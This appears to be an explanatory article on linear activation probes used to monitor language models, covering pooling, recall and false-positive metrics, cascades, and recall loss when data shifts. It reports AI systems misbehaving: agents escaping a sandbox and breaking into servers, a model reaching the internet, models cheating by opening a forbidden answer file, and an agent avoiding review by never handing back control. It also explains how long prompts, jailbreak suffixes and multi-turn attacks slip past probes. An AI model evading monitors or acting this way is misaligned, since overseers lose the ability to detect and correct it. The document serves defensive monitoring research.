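# Linear probes under distribution shift: recall on new data and training on missed cases

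## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for one to miss a case?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a neural network as input and outputs a single number. A higher number means that the state more closely resembles the network's states when it processed a certain kind of text, such as a request for help with a crime. AI safety researchers train probes on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, to flag harmful requests, deceptive answers and conversations in which somebody could come to serious harm. Running a probe adds almost no computation, because the model already computes its internal state to produce text. But a probe learns from a limited set of examples, so it may catch nearly every case in text like those examples and still miss many in other text.

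### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token gets a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called its activation. Probes often use activations from a layer near the middle. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31, chosen by cross-validation, of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

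If x is an activation with d entries, the probe computes

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where w holds one weight per entry and b is a constant. That is the whole classifier. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. The score rises as an activation moves along w and does not change as it moves at right angles to w, so whatever distinguishes two texts only at right angles to w is invisible to the probe.

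Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who used them to study image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They left the network unchanged and attached a separate linear classifier to each layer, which predicted the answer from a weighted sum of that layer's values. They compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error at naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

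### How a probe gets its weights

Training needs labelled examples. A positive is a case that the monitor should flag (label y = 1) and a negative is a case that it should let pass (y = 0). The usual method is logistic regression, which first squeezes the score into a probability, p = σ(w·x + b) with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and then looks for the w and b that minimise the average loss over n examples:

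L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

The bracket penalises confident mistakes. A positive with a score of +3 has p ≈ 0.95 and adds about 0.05 to the sum, whereas a positive with a score of −3 adds about 3.05. In each training step, an example changes w in proportion to (y − p)x, so badly misjudged examples change it much more than those the probe already gets right. The last term, called regularisation, keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

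There is a cheaper way, with no optimisation at all: average the activations of the positives, average those of the negatives, and subtract.

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. They argue for it with a case where logistic regression finds the wrong direction. Suppose true and false statements differ along one direction, and an unrelated feature varies along another direction that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts w away from the unrelated feature, which reduces the interference, while the difference of means stays on the direction that separates true from false. The tilt helps when new data resemble the training data, and for that case Marks and Tegmark give a corrected version, Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the two classes. This is linear discriminant analysis.

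With strong regularisation and equally many positives and negatives, logistic regression gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Coup probes*, a post about catching an AI system's attempts to seize power, derives this in a few steps. Strong regularisation keeps every p near one half, so each positive pushes w by about +½x and each negative by about −½x, and the sum points along μ⁺ − μ⁻. Which recipe detects better depends on the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared both on one 8-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression did better on deception and high-stakes conversations but worse on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

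### One score for a whole text

A text of a thousand tokens has a thousand activations at the chosen layer, and somebody has to decide how to get one score from them. This step is called pooling. The simplest choices are to read only the last token, to average over all tokens, or to take the maximum of the token scores. A moving average sits in between. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, update a running value at each token t,

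EMA_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·EMA_{t−1}

with α = 0.5 and s_t the token's score after the σ function, and use the highest value that the running average reaches.

In an invented example with raw scores, 990 tokens of a text score −1 and the ten tokens of a harmful passage each score 5. The mean is −0.94, which barely reflects the harmful passage, while the maximum is 5 and the moving average peaks just under 5. In a harmless text where one stray token scores 5 and the rest score −1, the maximum is again 5, but the moving average peaks at only 2. A cut-off at 3 would therefore miss the harmful text under the mean, flag both texts under the maximum, and classify both correctly under the moving average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the stray-token problem in practice by averaging over a sliding window during training, because one spuriously high token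 could otherwise flag an entire exchange.

"Max pooling" has two meanings. *Coup probes* scores every token and keeps the highest score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each vector entry across tokens and scores the resulting vector, which may match no token in the text. With w = (1, 1) and two tokens at (3, 0) and (0, 3), the first method gives 3 and the second gives 6. Mean pooling is unambiguous because averaging the vectors before scoring gives the same result as averaging the scores.

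No pooling rule is best on every task. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes were consistently bad at spotting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread over the text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found the last token best on its own task, with an average AUROC over 20 domains of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. (AUROC, explained below, is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for chance.) Some comparisons also put one rule at a disadvantage. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum scored up to 0.10 AUROC lower than the last token, but the experimenters had fitted the direction at the last token and then applied it to every token. They did not try a direction fitted across all positions.

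### Threshold, outcomes and metrics

To turn scores into decisions, somebody sets a threshold, and the probe flags every text that scores above it. Each text then falls into one of four cells. The counts here are invented and cover 10,000 conversations, 100 of them positive.

| | Flagged | Let pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
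| Negative | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

The 30 false negatives are the missed cases. The common metrics are all ratios of these counts:

- Recall, the share of positives that the probe flags, is 70/100 = 70%. Other names for it are the true positive rate and one minus the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate (FPR), the share of negatives that the probe flags, is 99/9,900 = 1%.
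- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positives, is 70/169, or about 41%.
- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 9,871/10,000, or about 98.7%.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate (FPR), so a recall figure means little without the corresponding FPR. Papers therefore often report recall at 1% FPR, which is 70% in this example.

Bajwa and Poesio define AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, and the four counts can only bound it. The example has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of one positive and one negative. In 70 × 9,801 = 686,070 of them, the positive is above the threshold and the negative is not, so the positive scores higher. In 30 × 99 = 2,970, the negative scores higher. The two scores in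 each remaining pair lie on the same side of the threshold and could be in either order, so the AUROC is between 0.693 and 0.997. If the positive scores higher in half of those remaining pairs, the AUROC is 0.845. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 and one with 0.75 could both produce this table and miss 30 cases.

*Coup probes* gives an example of setting the threshold. The experimenters trained a probe on layer 16 of Llama2-7B-Chat to detect advice on committing theft, with 43 positive examples in the training set. They scored 805 harmless answers from a public test set and placed the threshold so that 8 of them (1%) were false alarms. The probe then flagged all 46 theft answers they had held back, a recall of 100%. This is a small sample, and a probe with a true recall of 94% would also catch all 46 about one time in seventeen.

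### Ways in which the data can change

All these numbers are specific to the texts they were measured on. Distribution shift is any difference between a probe's training data and the data it is used on. It comes in several kinds, which often occur together.

The wording or topic of the inputs may change. *Coup probes* rewrote its theft answers as stories, translated them into French, and in one test replaced every space with a dot. Inputs may also get longer or span several turns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) placed requests for help with a cyberattack before, after or between whole code repositories, and built conversations that turn malicious only after several exchanges.

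Training and test text may come from different sources. McKenzie and colleagues trained on examples written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested largely on conversations and medical records written by people. For monitoring, it matters in particular whether the monitored model wrote the text itself (on-policy data) or whether people or another model did (off-policy data). The theft answers in *Coup probes* came from a different model with no safety training, because Llama2-7B-Chat refuses to give such advice by default.

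The share of positives may change even when the texts within each class stay the same. McKenzie and colleagues used test sets with half positives and half negatives, but real traffic is far from balanced. A probe with 70% recall and 1% FPR has a precision of about 99% on a balanced set, 41% in the table above, and under 7% when one text in a thousand is positive. Recall and FPR stay the same in all three cases because each is a ratio within one class.

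Finally, the developer may update the model. The same text can then produce different activations, and each weight in w applies to a particular entry of those activations. Alain and Bengio note that two separately trained copies of the same network might give their neurons entirely different roles, in which case weights fitted to one copy would be useless on the other. An update that starts from the existing model should change the activations much less than that, but one has to measure how much.

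### Hard false negatives and hard negatives

Some missed cases are near misses, just below the threshold, and a slightly lower threshold would catch them. A hard false negative is a positive that scores well below the threshold. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) gives an example from a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, using a threshold of 0.5. In a short exchange about finding a new hobby, the speaker mentions wanting help to cope with the stress of a recent diagnosis. The probe gave the exchange a score of 0.05, too low for any usable threshold to catch. The exchange is also an adversarial false negative, because a language model wrote it as part of a deliberate search for the probe's mistakes.

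A hard negative, by contrast, is a harmless case that resembles a positive and tends to set off a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues use the term this way, for example for a request to explain how a famous data breach happened, and so does older work on images. *Fine-Grained Hard Negative Mining* (2023), on finding dividing cells in tissue, follows the standard procedure. It trains a first model, ranks all negatives by that model's score, and keeps the highest-scoring ones for a second round of training.

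Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, use "hard negative" for malicious prompts that a detector lets through. They name the case after the detector's wrong verdict, whereas Kramár and colleagues name it after the true label. The difference matters because the two kinds of example have opposite effects in training. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018), which calls missed objects "hard positives", found that adding them raised recall but could introduce false alarms, while adding hard negatives reduced false alarms but sometimes lowered recall. "False negative" also has a second meaning. In the training of search systems, as in *RzenEmbed* (2025), it refers to a good match that the training procedure wrongly sampled as a negative, which is a labeling error rather than a detector's miss.

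## Why is a monitor judged by recall rather than accuracy?

Harmful exchanges are rare in real traffic, so a monitor's accuracy depends almost entirely on how it classifies harmless ones. In a hypothetical set of one million exchanges, 100 are harmful. A monitor that never flags anything misses all 100 but is still 99.99% accurate, because it is right about the other 999,900. A probe with 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of the harmful exchanges, but it is only 99.00% accurate because it also raises about 10,000 false alarms.

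Now suppose that the traffic changes and the probe's recall falls to 43%, while its FPR stays at 1%.

| Monitor | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.9900% |
| 95% recall, 1% FPR | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 98.9996% |
| 43% recall, 1% FPR | 43 | 57 | 9,999 | 98.9944% |
| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 999,900 | 0.0100% |

The probe now misses 57 harmful exchanges instead of 5, but its accuracy has fallen by only about 0.005 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop, because the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 100 from one set of a million exchanges to the next, which changes accuracy about twice as much.

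On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of recall and (1 − FPR), so it would show the drop by falling from 97% to 71%. But a balanced set doesn't show the low precision that comes with rare positives, so a developer needs recall and FPR separately.

One harmful exchange in 10,000 is a plausible rate. The news site AINews reports that a monitor OpenAI runs on its internal AI agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts among tens of millions of agent runs, and that many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The true rate of misbehaviour could be higher, since this count leaves out whatever the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees independently reported. That is 100% recall on cases people noticed, which may well be easier to detect.

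Recall is hard to measure in real traffic because someone has to know how many positives there were. Researchers therefore estimate it on labeled test sets, and the estimate holds for real traffic only if its positives resemble those in the test set.

### What a high AUROC leaves open

Many papers on probes report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of positives and so avoids the problem with accuracy, but it gives little weight to recall at low FPRs. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against FPR, which equals the average recall over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. FPRs below 1% therefore contribute at most 0.01 to the total. A probe that caught nothing at any FPR up to 1%, and everything at higher FPRs, would have an AUROC of 0.99.

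That is an extreme case, but ordinary score distributions also combine a respectable AUROC with poor recall. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless texts and a higher value, d, for harmful texts. Recall at 1% FPR then follows from AUROC in four steps, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

1. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful score S⁺ exceeds a random harmless score S⁻. The difference S⁺ − S⁻ is normal with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2).
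2. For an AUROC of 0.91, d/√2 = Φ⁻¹(0.91) ≈ 1.341, so d ≈ 1.896.
3. A threshold t that lets 1% of harmless texts through as false alarms satisfies Φ(t) = 0.99, so t ≈ 2.326.
4. Recall is the probability that a harmful score exceeds t, which is Φ(d − t) = Φ(−0.430) ≈ 0.33.

So the probe misses two thirds of harmful texts. The average harmful text scores 1.896, well above nearly all harmless ones but still below the threshold. In general,

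recall = Φ(√2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR))

which gives these values:

| AUROC | Recall at 10% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.91 | 73% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.995 | 99% | 91% | 71% |

Real scores may not follow this model, and even small departures can change recall a lot. If the AUROC stays at 0.91 and the harmless scores don't change, recall at 1% FPR drops to 5% when the harmful scores have half the spread and rises to 63% when they have twice the spread. There is no reliable way to convert a published AUROC into recall at a low FPR, so recall has to be measured directly.

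Measuring recall at a low FPR takes many harmless texts. With 1,000 of them, the threshold for 1% FPR depends on the ten that score highest, and the true FPR at that threshold could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Cunningham and colleagues, in their 2025 post on monitors that need little compute, consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and recall at any single FPR too noisy. As a compromise, they use log-space AUROC, the area under the curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10% when the FPR axis is logarithmic. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%, whereas on an ordinary axis it would count a tenth as much. Log-space AUROC is good for ranking monitors, but it doesn't measure how many cases a monitor will miss at a particular threshold.

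### Why recall matters most in the first stage

Probes are cheap enough to run on everything, so developers often put one at the front of a cascade. The probe scores all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a slower, more capable classifier, which makes the decision. If r₁ is the probe's recall and r₂ is the share of the harmful cases it passes on that the second stage then flags, the recall of the whole cascade is

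r = r₁ × r₂

Since r₂ can't exceed 1, r can't exceed r₁. A harmful case that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, so even a perfect second stage can't catch it.

False positive rates also multiply across the two stages, which reduces false alarms. If the probe in the million-exchange example has 98% recall at 5% FPR, it sends 98 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones to the second stage. If the second stage then flags 97% of those harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 95 harmful exchanges with about 500 false alarms. The single probe in the first example raised about 20 times as many false alarms to catch the same number. But if the probe's recall falls to 43%, the cascade catches only about 42 harmful exchanges, and even a perfect second stage would catch only one more.

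A false alarm in the first stage costs only some computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

Cost = Cost₁ + f × Cost₂

where f is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second stage. (They leave out harmful inputs as a negligible share of real traffic.) In their illustrative figures, a probe costs 0.1% as much as the model it monitors, and the strongest second stage costs as much as that model. Such a cascade is ten times cheaper than running the second stage on everything as long as f stays below 9.9%. The probe can therefore operate at nearly 10% FPR, where, by the table above, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 85% of positives instead of the 50% it catches at 1%.

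Their experiments support the design. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons, and tested them partly on ways of disguising requests that were absent from the training data. A moving-average probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the monitored model. Using the probe as a first stage reduced the compute needed for the strongest classifier more than tenfold without significantly hurting performance.

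Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so a lenient probe removes more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct detections. The second stage can then use a lower threshold at the same overall FPR and catch more of the positives it receives. The cascade's recall still can't exceed the probe's (r ≤ r₁).

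An attacker gains more from this two-stage structure than a fixed test set would suggest, because fooling the probe is enough. Cunningham and colleagues raise this problem. The human attackers whose prompts they used had been attacking other models and knew nothing of the probes, so the results are weak evidence of recall against someone trying to evade a probe. They suggest letting the probe's score feed into the second stage's decision, or having the probe sort inputs into harmless, harmful and unsure and send only the unsure ones to the second stage. Neither change catches a harmful input that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

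Several safeguards together have higher recall when any one of them is enough to catch a case. If two monitors each have 80% recall and make independent mistakes, they catch 64% of cases when both must flag a case and 96% when one flag is enough. With the one-flag rule, however, the combined false positive rate is nearly the sum of the two monitors' rates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as defence in depth, in which other layers help when one fails. A sandbox can help in this way because it restricts an agent whether or not a monitor flags anything. The second stage of a cascade can't catch what the first stage misses, because it only receives the cases the first stage passes on.

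### Cascades in use

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, reports a cascade of this kind. A linear probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separately trained language model. The system refuses about 0.05% of production traffic. The second stage therefore lets through about 99% of what the probe flags, and the probe's threshold would be far too low if a flag alone led to a refusal. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation of the classifier it was compared with. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

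Google similarly uses probes to screen for misuse in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing probes with a prompted classifier (a language model instructed to judge the text) gave the best accuracy while using little compute, and their findings informed the Gemini probes.

OpenAI uses probes to watch its own agents for signs of deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists four layers of monitoring: activation probes, a language model reviewer, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation, with people responding at the end. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means some false alarms. OpenAI also sends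 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag for further review. This raises the maximum possible recall only slightly. If a probe catches 43% of cases, the maximum rises to about 46%.

OpenAI sends some traffic straight to the model reviewer without using the probes. This includes its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which models earn rewards for completing tasks, and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex. The probes' recall doesn't limit what the reviewer can catch in this traffic, but OpenAI pays for a full review of all of it.

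There is little public evidence about what share of misbehaviour OpenAI's monitoring system catches. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates in figures. The post does describe a replay of an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran its strengthened monitors on a recording of the agents' behaviour. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay resembles a test on training data. In September, a model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, and the live monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. This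 is better evidence because the episode was new, but a system with almost any recall could have caught a single case.

Coverage limits recall just as a first stage does. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the evaluations where the July incident began, so recall for those agents was zero. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then spent three weeks testing the version of the monitoring system in place until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unreviewed between May and July. If that much was missed and misbehaviour was spread evenly across all the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor, recall could not have exceeded about 90%, even with flawless detectors. An agent could also postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act without handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has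 fixed most of the vulnerabilities.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. It can work as the first stage of a cascade, where it is equivalent to having no first stage and running the second stage on all traffic, as OpenAI does for Codex. It is useless as the last stage, because each flag at that point blocks a user or takes up a reviewer's time.

In the example of a million exchanges, the probe with 95% recall raises 10,094 flags. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for every harmful exchange found. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, reports real counts for a detector that reads the record of an agent's actions instead of its activations. Reviewers went through 610 flagged sessions, confirmed 21 detections, classed 561 as authorised engineering and security work, and remained uncertain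 about the other 28. So precision was between 3% and 8%. Many of the false alarms were tasks such as security reviews and permission checks, which involve the same steps as an attack, and reviewers had to look at who had asked for what.

Too many false alarms can also lower the recall of the whole system, because people stop responding. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI lets only its most advanced training runs page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page staff only during office hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic.

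How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how bad a miss is. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which leads to a strange choice of threshold when harms are rare. In the normal model, take a probe with 95% recall at 1% FPR and choose the threshold that maximises accuracy on the million exchanges. The probe then raises only about 8 false alarms, but it catches 37 harmful exchanges instead of the 95 it catches at 1% FPR. At the 1% FPR threshold, an exchange that only just gets flagged has odds of about 1 to 2,600 of being harmful, so that threshold makes sense if a miss is as bad as 2,600 false alarms. Missing help with a biological weapon might be far worse than that, at least if a false alarm means only a second automated check, but missing a mildly rude answer clearly isn't as bad. Developers weigh misses and false alarms differently, and Kramár and colleagues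 give false alarms the heavier weight in evaluating their probes.

Positives aren't always rare. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. In a later Goodfire experiment that Booth describes, models had to solve maths puzzles and were told not to open a file containing the answers. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. If 90% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that flags nothing is only 10% accurate. However, Goodfire designed that experiment to tempt the models, so it doesn't show how common cheating is in ordinary use.

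The FPR also depends on which harmless texts the experimenters use. Cunningham and colleagues included prompts from OR-Bench, a collection with many harmless requests that look harmful, and expected a much higher FPR on them than on typical user traffic. A threshold that gives 1% FPR on such a set is stricter than one that gives 1% on everyday conversations, so the same probe shows lower recall. Recall figures at 1% FPR from two papers may therefore be based on quite different thresholds.

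## How much recall do probes lose on new kinds of request?

The clearest evidence comes from tests that keep the probe and threshold fixed while varying the kind of request. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe, a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, caught 86% of short attack requests. At the same threshold, it caught fewer than 1% of attack requests placed inside very long prompts.

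### One threshold, five kinds of attack

The training set contained 1,928 short attacks and only 41 that unfold over several turns. It also had ordinary harmless prompts and two sets of hard negatives, one of short cybersecurity questions and one of multi-turn conversations. The threshold came from a separate validation set and the final error rates from a test set, and no prompt appeared in more than one of these three sets. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product, those for validation were non-coding prompts from another, and those for testing were coding prompts.

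For each probe, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold τ that minimises

weighted error(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ·errorᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

where errorᵢ is the share of validation dataset i that the probe gets wrong. The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Ordinary prompts get the largest weight because they make up nearly all real traffic.

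The validation set has only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so long and multi-turn prompts don't affect the threshold. In practice, the rule minimises (50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate)/55. Lowering the threshold reduces this weighted error only if it catches more than ten extra percentage points of attacks for each percentage point it adds to the FPR.

The averaging linear probe then had these results on the test set:

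| Attacks | In training data | In validation data | Missed | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | yes | yes | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Rewritten by an AI red-teamer | no | no | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Multi-turn | yes (41 examples) | no | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| Long prompts | no | no | 99.1% | 0.9% |

The probe flagged 1.05% of the ordinary short prompts in the test set, so these recall figures happen to be close to recall at a 1% false positive rate on those prompts.

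The jailbreak row is the most directly comparable to the first row. Kramár and colleagues applied published tricks to short attacks, such as adding a suffix that makes a model more likely to comply. The harmful requests stayed the same, but the probe missed about five times as many of them. The multi-turn row shows that a few training examples of a new format may not be enough.

The threshold also has a large effect. An earlier version of the rule gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. The same kind of probe then flagged only 0.06% of ordinary prompts but missed 30% of short attacks, 89% of jailbreaks and every long attack. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the miss rates were so high.

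Poor training may cause part of the loss. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public datasets, such as news topics and ethical judgments, using a different model. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81 on these datasets, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. They think their training settings suited probes with many more parameters. A better-trained linear probe might therefore miss fewer short or multi-turn attacks, but it would still have trouble with long prompts if it averaged over all tokens.

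### Why averaging fails on long prompts

Suppose that a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, every other token in the prompt scores −1, and the threshold is 0. If n is the total number of tokens, the mean score is

mean = −1 + (50/n) × 5

The 5 is the difference between a harmful token's score and a harmless one's.

| Harmless tokens around the request | Mean score | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- |
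| 0 | 4.00 | yes |
| 100 | 0.67 | yes |
| 1,000 | −0.76 | no |
| 900,000 | −0.9997 | no |

The last row is realistic for this test, because the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them from entire code repositories. Kramár and colleagues built the long attacks in a similar way. In the example, the harmful request raises the prompt's mean by less than 0.0003. The means of two harmless repositories would probably differ by much more, so no threshold could separate the attacks from ordinary code. Better weights wouldn't help much, because each harmful token would have to score about 18,000 to raise the mean to 0.

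An attention probe has the same problem in a milder form. It weights each token in proportion to e^a, where a is a second learned score. For the 50 harmful tokens to have half of the total weight among 100 others, their a must exceed the others' by ln 2 ≈ 0.7. Among 900,000 others, it must exceed theirs by ln 18,000 ≈ 9.8. Short training prompts don't require such a large gap. The attention probe of Kramár and colleagues, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of long attacks.

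### What taking the maximum costs

The moving-average probe uses the same weights as a linear probe trained with averaging, but its score is the peak of a running average. This change cut the miss rate from 99.1% to 1.7% on long attacks, from 63.3% to 5.4% on multi-turn attacks, and from 70.5% to 3.0% on known jailbreaks. So a linear probe trained on mostly short prompts can detect the harmful passage in all three settings, and averaging caused most of the lost recall.

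The gain came with many more false alarms. The moving-average probe still flagged only 1.0% of ordinary short prompts, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long ones, compared with 0.5% under averaging. It also flagged 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives, compared with 8%. Every false alarm rate printed for that last set is a multiple of 1/61, so it probably contained only 61 conversations, which would mean the probe flagged 46. With so few conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%.

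Long prompts cause more false alarms when the probe uses the maximum score across positions, because each extra position is another chance to exceed the threshold by accident. Suppose each position in a harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A text of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Neighbouring scores in real text are correlated, so the increase should be smaller, but a threshold chosen on short prompts will still be too low for long ones.

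The moving-average probe had a higher weighted error on the test data than the averaging probe (8.6% compared with 6.2%), even though the averaging probe missed nearly all long attacks. This is because false alarms on ordinary traffic count so heavily in the weighted error. A developer who only wanted a first stage for a cascade might well prefer the moving-average probe.

### Designs that keep most of the recall

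Kramár and colleagues looked for probes that detect a short harmful passage with fewer false alarms. These probes are not linear, because each activation first goes through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units.

One design, MultiMax, has several heads. Each head h has its own vector v_h and takes the highest score of any token, and the probe adds up the results:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

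Here y_j is the network's output for token j. Different heads can pick different tokens, and harmless tokens elsewhere can't dilute a high score. But a stray token can still set off an alarm, so the rolling-window attention probe instead takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

The alternative is to keep the attention probe and train it on long prompts. This worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out.

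The next table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which was instructed to classify each prompt. The first four columns of figures are miss rates, and the last three are false positive rates.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Long attacks | Ordinary short | Harmless long | Multi-turn hard negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
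| Linear, average | 13.7% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.6% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
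| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

A fix for one kind of shift may not help much with another. The rolling-window probe recovers nearly all the recall on long prompts without training on any, and it flags only 1.2% of harmless long prompts. But it misses about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that an AI red-teamer rewrote. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them from 88% to 1%, but its miss rate on multi-turn attacks only from 36% to 29%.

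Results also vary with the random starting point of training, so Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these runs to see how much this randomness mattered, the rolling-window probe beat both linear probes every time. It performed about as well as the best probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an automated program-search system.

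### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues also combined their probes with Gemini in a cascade that sends Gemini only the uncertain prompts, those with probe scores between two thresholds.

One such cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the cascade sent only a small share of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues give this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error, because the probe was more reliable than Flash on prompts to which the probe gave very high or very low scores.

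These results are weaker evidence about recall than the miss rates above, because the weighted error combines misses with false alarms and gives false alarms more weight. It could fall without any rise in recall. The error bars of most cascades also overlap. Kramár and colleagues compared thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the best cascade look slightly better than it is.

### An early test with little loss

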